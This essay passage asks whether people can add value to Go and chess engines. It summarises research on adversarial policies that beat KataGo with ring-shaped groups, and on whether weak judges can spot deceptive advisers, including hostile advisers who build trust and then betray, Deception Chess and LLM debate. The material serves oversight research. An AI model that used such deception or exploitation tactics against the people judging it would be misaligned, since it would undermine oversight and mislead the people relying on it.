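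| True difference in points | Chance of choosing the better move |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |

The 5-point error is an assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. With an error of only 2 points, the person would still be right 60% of the time when the moves differ by half a point. A referee has to be right more often than the stronger engine to add value, so if that engine were right in 60% of such disagreements, the person would at best match it.

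Half a point can still decide the game, as it did for Ke Jie, but a person has no independent way to measure a difference that small. In chess, a human referee might notice that one engine has ignored a blocked pawn structure. In an open Go position, the difference may come from slightly better influence on one side of the board and slightly weaker stones on the other, with no single feature to check.

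Training with engines makes a human referee's judgement better but less independent. A professional who has studied with KataGo for years has probably learned some of its mistakes along with its strengths. When KataGo disagrees with another engine, that professional may side with KataGo because its move looks familiar. A player trained before 2016 would be more independent, but also more likely to reject a good move such as the early 3-3 invasion.

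### Where professionals can still check the answer

People have a better basis for judging local fights, where they can calculate sequences of moves. Go players call this "reading", and professionals practise it from childhood on problems with definite answers. In many of these problems, the player must work out whether a surrounded group can survive. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A strong player can often read such a position to the end and prove the answer without estimating influence or trusting an engine.

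Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo came from a fight. On move 78 of the fourth game, Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black stones in the centre, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Later analysis suggested that a correct reply would have refuted the move, so the win depended on AlphaGo misreading the fight.

In the first game of the 2026 match, Shin Jin-seo started a fight early, and KataGo's counterattack was decisive. He won the last game by avoiding fights and concentrating on territory, according to 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). The match therefore doesn't show that people now read better than engines. A professional who wants to beat KataGo should apparently keep the position simple.

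A referee's task is easier than Shin's was, because checking a fight that two engines have already analysed takes less skill than winning one against them. Suppose one engine predicts that a group of 20 stones will die and the other predicts that it will live. Their score estimates will differ by at least 40 points, because capturing the group gains both the stones and the space they occupied. If the fight is confined to one area, a professional may be able to work out the result and say which engine is wrong.

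Strong engines seldom disagree about such a large group, so this skill will rarely decide a game. It matters most where engines misread groups for reasons mostly unrelated to how deep the fight is, as they have with groups whose stones form a ring.

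## Positions that Go engines misjudge and people do not

Groups of stones that form a ring are the clearest example of something amateurs can judge better than a superhuman Go engine.

A player can capture a Go group that lacks two eyes by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. When two such groups surround each other, each side races to fill the other's liberties. If Black's group has five liberties, White's has seven and it is Black's turn, Black needs seven moves to capture and White needs only five. Black will lose the race and has to save the group some other way.

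A cyclic group is a chain of stones that closes on itself in a ring, usually with a few enemy stones inside. If the opponent surrounds the ring from outside, the group still needs two eyes, a way out or a timely capture to survive, like any other group. An amateur who counts the liberties can see the danger, but a strong engine may rate the group as safe until just before the opponent captures it.

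### An opponent trained to beat one engine

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) discovered this weakness by training a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played only against fixed versions of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that worked against KataGo in particular. It started with random play against an early version, then faced stronger versions and longer searches as it improved.

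The first adversary won through a technicality. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost every game. A second adversary, trained against this version, learned to capture cyclic groups.

The table shows how it did against the strongest KataGo network of the time, with the ban on passing removed. A visit is one descent through the search tree, and KataGo needs only a few hundred visits per move to play better than any person.

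| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, and even that many may not be enough. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

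The adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and ended up with a beginner's rank. In one typical game against KataGo, it was losing badly within ten moves. On move 20 it started a small square of four stones that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded them with a ring of its own stones. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded that ring. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and Wang and colleagues thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move.

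Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the same trap without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest available opponent on KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Under the Elo formula, his 14 wins in 15 games would put him about 460 points above the bot, but that gap doesn't predict how he would do in a normal game. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so no single scale of playing strength can describe all three results.

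### How far the defences held

KataGo's developers began training it on cyclic groups in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its practice games from such positions, many of them chosen by hand, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

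Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two defences they developed. In one defence, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The table shows how often each network lost to an adversary trained specifically against it.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
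|---|---|---|
| December 2023, a year after cyclic training began | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds, it almost always beat the adversaries it had practised against. Another adversary, trained from an earlier starting point, won 81% of its games against this version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, Tseng and colleagues could always find some adversary that won often, and finding it usually took far less computing than training the engine.

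Nearly all the successful adversaries used rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside them. A person who knows how to defend against one variant could almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo's training against one variant didn't carry over to the next.

One adversary beat KataGo in a new way, by creating a shape in which KataGo gave away two stones, apparently in order to capture one back. Go's superko rule forbade the recapture because it would have repeated an earlier board position, and the adversary rescued a group that had looked dead. The adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. After KataGo's developers added such positions to the training, it lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network.

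The newer networks are also harder to exploit by hand. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine beats the December 2023 network when it plays without search. But according to the site, the attack requires more precision as the engine searches more, and it is difficult for people to learn.

### Why a ring causes the mistake

David Wu, KataGo's lead developer, suspects that the network counts the same liberties more than once. Information about a group spreads through the network from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network may have no way to detect that it has returned to where it started. In the race described earlier, counting Black's five liberties twice would give ten, more than White's seven, so the doomed group would appear to be winning.

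Wang and colleagues found some support for this by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the fate of every group were the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was clearest in a few components of a late layer of the network, and training on cyclic groups changed the same components. So the ring itself seems to trigger the mistake, although the experiment doesn't show that double counting is the cause.

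Another suggested cause was KataGo's convolutional network. It had the same local design as Leela's earlier networks, so it might have learned a way of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go engine with a transformer instead. With a long search, it played at about the level of the best professionals and won two of three games against professional opponents. A retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer engine even misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where no two points are far apart. A much deeper transformer might do better, but convolution can't be the whole explanation.

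The rarity of rings probably matters more. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about the Tseng study, a KataGo developer explains that rings seldom occur when the engine plays itself, yet come in very many variants. A ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the stones inside can be alive, dead or undecided. According to KataGo's training site, the public training run has produced more than 95 million games, so a shape that occurs once in 10,000 games would have appeared about 9,500 times. Even that many examples may be too few to learn from if they are spread over thousands of variants. Both sides in these games also misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to punish the other's mistake.

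This explanation best fits the results of the defences, since training reliably fixed the variants KataGo had practised but helped much less with the others. The same developer thinks the two-stone gift has a similar cause. The shape is harmless in most games, and the superko rule almost never matters, so the network apparently never learned the one case where the rule does matter.

### Where the engines stand in 2026

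KataGo has improved a lot since these tests. Its training site announced a large and very strong network in April 2026, and transformer networks followed later in the year. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says the transformer networks misread complicated fights less often, though AI Sensei sells game analysis based on them. No one seems to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a newly trained adversary. The earlier transformer result suggests that changing the design won't fix the weakness by itself, but the new networks may also have learned from several more years of cyclic positions.

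Researchers still report the problem. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure players' mistakes, but mentions that certain group configurations can systematically mislead such engines.

Ke Jie, AlphaGo's opponent in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people could now beat the best Go engines. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, he advised playing like an idiot, with messy moves that the engine passively follows until it collapses, and said this worked even after giving the engine nine stones. He called it exploiting a bug, not winning through real strength. His description resembles Pelrine's method, but Ifeng doesn't say which engines he meant or include any games, so its report is weak evidence about the newest networks.

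### Ladders and other blind spots

The ladder is one of the first tactics a beginner learns. One player keeps threatening to capture a group, and the other keeps extending it by one stone, so the chase runs diagonally across the board. The fleeing stones escape if they reach a friendly stone and are captured if they reach the edge or an enemy stone. A person can follow the diagonal by eye, but an engine may have to search dozens of moves ahead.

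ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). KataGo's developers solved the problem with a separate routine that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network. KataGo also receives exact liberty counts, because engines sometimes failed to see that they could capture a very large group at once.

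Openings such as the Flying Dagger needed a different fix. This corner opening is so complicated that a player who doesn't know certain unusual moves will fall behind, so KataGo's developers added a large collection of its variations to the training games. Tseng and colleagues didn't have this collection for their transformer engine, which lost to the professional Ryan Li after he played the Flying Dagger.

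Wang and colleagues also constructed a position where the winning plan is simple but long. Black has a row of separate groups and must connect them all to capture a large white group. Whenever White plays between two groups, Black only has to connect those two. A person could follow this rule for as long as necessary, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Like Penrose's chess fortress, the position is very unlikely to occur in a real game.

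Once developers know about such a weakness, they can often fix it with a few lines of code or some extra training. A human partner who helps by reading ladders is therefore useful only until the next release. The weakness with cyclic groups has lasted longer because nobody has found a fix that covers all the variants.

### How much would a human partner gain?

Pelrine's wins show that a person can beat an engine by steering it into a position it misjudges. A human partner has the opposite task of keeping the engine out of such positions. How much this helps depends almost entirely on the opponent.

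Wang and colleagues describe cyclic groups as very uncommon in normal play but don't give a frequency. Suppose, as a guess, that in one game out of 1,000 a person could win where the engine alone would lose because of a cyclic group. In a match between equals, this would raise the team's score by a tenth of a percentage point, or less than one Elo point, which is too little to detect in any realistic match.

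A human partner could make a large difference against an opponent that builds rings on purpose. The May 2024 network scored only 44% against its adversary at 65,536 visits, and a partner who prevented every loss would raise that to 100%. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend correctly against their attacks virtually 100% of the time, so this would be the clearest case of synergy in either game. Nobody seems to have played such a match, however.

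In Go, a contest between a centaur (a person playing with an engine's help) and its own engine would be harder to interpret, because a person who knew a trick for beating the engine might win without using its advice. The win would show that the person understood a position that the engine misjudged, but not that the two play better together against other opponents.

A referee, who can only choose between the engines' moves, would gain less than a partner who can propose moves, because different engines tend to share the weakness. The adversary trained against KataGo also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either. People have since used rings to beat other engines, including Tencent's FineArt. If both engines propose moves elsewhere on the board while the ring is dying, the referee has no good move to choose.

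### Would anyone notice?

Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs can defend, but their definition assumes an all-knowing observer who picks when to hand a decision to a person. The person gets no hint about the right move, but being asked at all is a strong hint that something is wrong. They included the observer because a person choosing when to step in would have to anticipate the engine's failures or play better than it in general, which is often unrealistic.

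A person working with an engine has no such observer. In a 250-move game, the person might have to notice one critical moment while the engine's estimated winning probability is above 99%. Strong players know that engines are usually right about positions the players don't understand, so they have good reason to ignore a vague worry.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness before their program did. The researchers hadn't known about it themselves. The position almost never appears, so it was easy to miss, but the episode shows that people who can judge a position correctly may not discover that engines misjudge it.

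However, ordinary players on KGS regularly beat the adversary, so they must have dealt with its threats often enough during real games. They were protecting their own stones, though, and had no superhuman engine rating the position as safe.

Rings are much easier to notice now that players know about them. A human partner could accept every engine move until a ring starts to form, then count liberties. Because rings rarely form, the partner would have few opportunities to replace a good move with a bad one.

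### Could a program do the checking?

A simple program could do most of this job. It can trace connected stones, detect when they enclose enemy stones, and count the liberties exactly. Neither boredom nor the engine's confidence would affect its results. It would also have to flag rings with a stone missing and rings whose parts are only loosely connected, since engines seem to misjudge some of these too, and a few false alarms would do little harm.

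Deciding what to do after an alarm is harder. More search often helps. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had blundered at 1,600. But search alone isn't reliable, since KataGo failed on five positions even with a billion visits.

Another option is a program that proves whether a group can live. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* analyses 83 problems that such programs have solved on a full-size board. The programs save work by ignoring moves outside the area that matters. Identifying the moves that matter would probably be much harder for a ring, which may stretch across a quarter of the board and be in capturing races with several groups at once.

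A crude rule might be enough to defend against ring attacks. In the attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, the defender could capture the stones inside the ring before losing the ring itself. A program could make that capture whenever the ring was short of liberties and the engine was far ahead. The rule would sometimes waste a move, but an engine that leads by 50 points would still be well ahead. For known kinds of ring, the rule could probably replace the person, at least in most games. People would still have an advantage with weaknesses that nobody has identified yet, but they would have to notice them unprompted, and they failed to do that with rings.

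### Finding the right move as well as the mistake

A person can know that an engine's evaluation is wrong and still not know what to play. Rings of stones are unusually easy in this respect, because a person can see both the danger and a remedy from the same observation. The remedy doesn't have to be the best move, as long as it keeps the position winning.

In a closer game, the person might have to decide whether saving the ring is worth the territory lost elsewhere. The engine would be little help, because its comparison of all the other moves may also wrongly count the ring as safe. The person would have to estimate territory and influence without it, which even professionals do much less accurately than engines.

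Players can also make the right move for the wrong reason. One version of the adversary had more trouble beating an early KataGo network because the network made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save a group. Human beginners do the same when they rush to capture stones that are already dead. Tseng and colleagues point out that beginners lose this protection as they learn not to waste moves.

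Wang and colleagues examined 25 of KataGo's losses at 10 million visits and found that its last chance to win came, on average, about eight moves before the capture. A human partner who noticed the danger after that would know that the engine's 99% win estimate was wrong but could no longer save the game.

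## Whether a weaker player can tell which stronger adviser to trust

An engine gives a move, an evaluation and a line of play, but the person has to work out the reasons. An adviser who argues for a move gives a weaker player more information, but also more ways to be misled, especially if the adviser is lying. Chess is convenient for testing this because the advisers can be much stronger than the player choosing between them, and an engine can check afterwards who was right.

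### An adviser who may want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a game in which a player is randomly assigned an adviser, a program far stronger than either player. The adviser is designed to make the player either win or lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which kind of adviser they have. Miller and colleagues wanted to learn how people might handle advice from a superintelligent AI they couldn't trust.

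They would set the odds so that ignoring all the advice is better than following all of it. Suppose a friendly adviser's move raises the chance of winning by g, a hostile one's lowers it by h, and the adviser is friendly with probability p. Following blindly pays only when

p × g > (1 - p) × h

If g is 5 percentage points and h is 30, p must be above 86%. A player who is already losing has little left to lose, so h is small and even dubious advice is worth following. Miller and colleagues wanted to track such positions because following advice in them doesn't show whether the player has good judgement.

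A game with doors shows when a player can learn which kind of adviser they have. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and gets advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly adviser points to the great prize first. A hostile adviser never would, so the player knows whether to trust the second piece of advice. But suppose another door hides a trap that does enormous damage if the player opens it second. A hostile adviser will now point to the great prize first to gain the player's trust.

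Chess is more like the game with the trap. A hostile adviser can recommend 30 good moves and then one that loses. A friendly adviser would have recommended the same 30, so those moves don't help the player tell the two apart. In Keren's simulation, one well-timed strong move helped a weak player a lot, and one well-timed bad move could presumably do a lot of harm. But the hostile adviser takes a risk, because 30 good moves may leave the player with a position that is easy to win. A friendly adviser's best move may look so strange that the player rejects it.

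Miller and colleagues outlined how to train both kinds of adviser using AlphaZero's method, but did not build them. They also suggested letting a friendly and a hostile adviser debate in front of the player.

### Two games of Deception Chess

People tried something similar three years later on LessWrong, a forum where many members discuss AI risk. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which three human advisers discussed each move with a weaker player in an online chat. One was honest, and the other two secretly tried to make the player lose.

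| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Rated roughly 800-900 (US scale) | New to chess |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500-1600 (US scale) | Roughly 1900 (Chess.com scale) |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200-1300 (US scale) | Komodo 10, listed at 1400 but probably weaker |
| Time limit | 3 hours, about 2½ used | 3 hours, just over 2 used |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Player's guess about the advisers | Wrong, with 70% confidence | Right about both liars |

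The player who won misjudged his advisers, while the player who lost judged them correctly, so finding a good move is evidently a different task from identifying the liar.

Alex, the first player, mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers. He took agreement among all three advisers as a good sign and avoided anything that looked risky. On move 17 a liar persuaded him to advance a pawn, which was his first big mistake. On move 21 the honest adviser supported an active queen move, and the other liar, Aphyer, warned that the queen might get trapped. Aphyer had invented this danger, but an engine later showed that it was real. The lie saved Alex from a possible disaster and made him trust Aphyer more. On move 30 he rejected the honest adviser's plan for reaching a simple winning ending because it involved a sacrifice that looked suspicious.

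Aphyer planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray Alex later, much like the hostile adviser in the game with the trap. But Komodo played so badly that the game ended before Aphyer could betray Alex. Alex's win suggests that the advice helped, since a player rated 400 points below the opponent should score only about 9%. However, the ratings were guesses, and nobody tested how Alex did against Komodo without advisers.

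In the second game, the beginner was short of time on move 22 when a liar suggested taking a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. The player took the rook anyway and lost his queen. After the game, he said he was sure the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, though losing the queen may have convinced him. He had also misread chess notation and hadn't realised there were two liars. Because he couldn't follow lines more than a move or two deep, the advisers had to argue from general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to show why his moves were better.

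One win and one loss are consistent with any true winning rate from about 1% to 99%. Zane later wrote that he never organised more than two games.

### The line the judge didn't ask about

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) made the test much quicker by asking forum readers to judge single positions. He wrote the arguments for both advisers himself. In the first debate, three of the five readers who gave a view, including one rated 2100 on the US scale, preferred the weaker move. Another reader, Zane, preferred the stronger move, but mainly because it looked less human than the other and he suspected that an engine had found it. The two moves were fairly close in strength, so choosing the weaker one would have done little harm.

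The second debate was a better test. White could defend a pawn with h3, which an engine evaluated at +2, or play h4, which it evaluated at -2. The honest adviser recommended h3 and the deceptive one h4. A reader rated about 1450 questioned both at length, decided with 75% confidence that the deceptive adviser was honest, and chose h4.

Black's refutation of h4 began with the capture of a pawn on g4. The deceptive adviser had mentioned this capture at the start, along with a line in which White came out ahead in material. The reader accepted the line and used their questions on other replies. When they asked about a different first move, the honest adviser warned that almost the same sequence left Black slightly better despite White's extra material. The reader didn't connect this with h4. Even with an engine's analysis, they couldn't see why Black was winning in the position six moves into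 the refutation.

So being able to check a line is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which line to check. The reader could follow many of the variations they asked about, but the deceptive adviser only had to keep the reader's attention away from one. Willis's rules made this easier, because the advisers answered the reader's questions but didn't respond to each other's claims. If they had been allowed to, the honest adviser could have pointed to the capture on g4, but the reader would still have had to decide which adviser had evaluated the final position correctly.

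Looking for suspicious omissions didn't reliably help either. A reader rated about 1400 distrusted advisers who skipped some of the opponent's replies, and leaned towards the honest adviser in both debates. But the 1450 player turned against the honest adviser in the first debate partly because its analysis missed a strong reply.

### Opposition and suspicion

Tests outside chess suggest that a second adviser is most useful when the first is wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) had weaker language models judge arguments by stronger ones on several kinds of task. Compared with watching a debate between two advisers, the judges did slightly better with a single adviser who argued for the correct answer, but much worse with one who argued for a wrong answer.

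How much debate helps a judge also depends on the task. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate has helped in reading tests where the judge can't see the passage, because the debaters can reveal evidence from it, but the gains have been smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Chess is probably more like those subjects, since the judge can already see the whole board and lacks only the ability to calculate what follows.

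A much larger chess experiment also used language models in place of people. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discuss four candidate moves and vote. Stockfish supplied the candidates and scored the choices. The team played 20 games under each condition against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200.

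In the median game, the team finished about two pawns ahead with four honest members, but nearly three pawns behind with one highly practised deceiver. A weak but honest member did much less damage. Warning the team that one member might be deceptive helped a great deal when there was a deceiver. When there wasn't, the warning left it about a pawn and a half worse off, as honest members started accusing one another. A copy of the same model, asked to read the discussions and identify deceivers, missed 61% of them.

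With only twenty games, chance could have affected the results a lot. The warned team even did better with the strongest deceiver than with no deceiver. The deceiver was also the same model as its teammates, so the experiment did not test a weak judge facing stronger advisers. But the warning had a drawback that is relevant to human partners: someone who expects an engine to be wrong will catch more of its errors and also reject more of its good moves.

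### Explanations that satisfy and explanations that teach

People may not notice whether an explanation has taught them anything. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave about 100 online workers chess puzzles involving two basic tactics. During practice, everyone who made a mistake saw the correct move. One group received no explanation, another an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third a useful one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A fork attacks two pieces at once.

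On later puzzles attempted without help, the group that had received useful explanations averaged 0.129 on a measure combining speed and accuracy, compared with 0.102 for the group given empty explanations and 0.110 for the group given none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. Participants still rated the two kinds about equally for satisfaction and explanatory power.

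Shymanski and colleagues excluded 44% of the test attempts, mostly because people hadn't finished or seemed to be guessing, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, a player who trusts whichever adviser gives the more satisfying explanation may be easily misled by an empty argument.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A judge could also become better at the game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether players at the highest level can improve, using ideas they extracted from AlphaZero's network.

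The network converts each position into long lists of numbers, and one layer alone has 16,384 of them. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in this space, represented by a list of weights v. For each starting position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with one it had considered and rejected. Writing z⁺ and z⁻ for the network's numbers along the two continuations, they looked for the weights that

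minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … while keeping v·z⁺ > v·z⁻ at every step

The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. The condition requires v·z to be larger in the preferred continuation, and the minimisation keeps the concept simple by setting most weights to zero. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Most of the resulting concepts were not useful for teaching. To find difficult ideas, the researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of the program by training it on example positions and testing it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts better than human games did.

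Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or verbal explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
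|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work a few moves later, when it would otherwise have lost. A judge choosing between the two bishop moves would have to know to examine that sacrifice. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the training and two of four after it.

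Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, however, the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

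The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared the grandmasters only with their own earlier scores, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from learning to expect strange moves. They acknowledge the second possibility but consider it less likely with players this experienced. They did run a control for the program they taught, which improved less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied ordinary AlphaZero continuations.

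Some engine knowledge may also be hard to put into human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another grandmaster-level network. Its early layers represented familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50% to 65% in the deeper layers. The network could still be using unnamed ideas that people can learn from examples, as the grandmasters apparently did.

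The grandmasters also knew that AlphaZero was trustworthy, so they never had to decide whether to believe it. Their results suggest that strong players can learn from a better adviser, but don't show whether they can identify one. A follow-up could train one group on a set of concepts and another on unrelated positions, then show both groups new positions with two advisers arguing for different moves. About 200 independent choices per group would be enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing. Comparing the two groups reliably would take more choices, but at 20 minutes each, this would still be far quicker than playing whole games.
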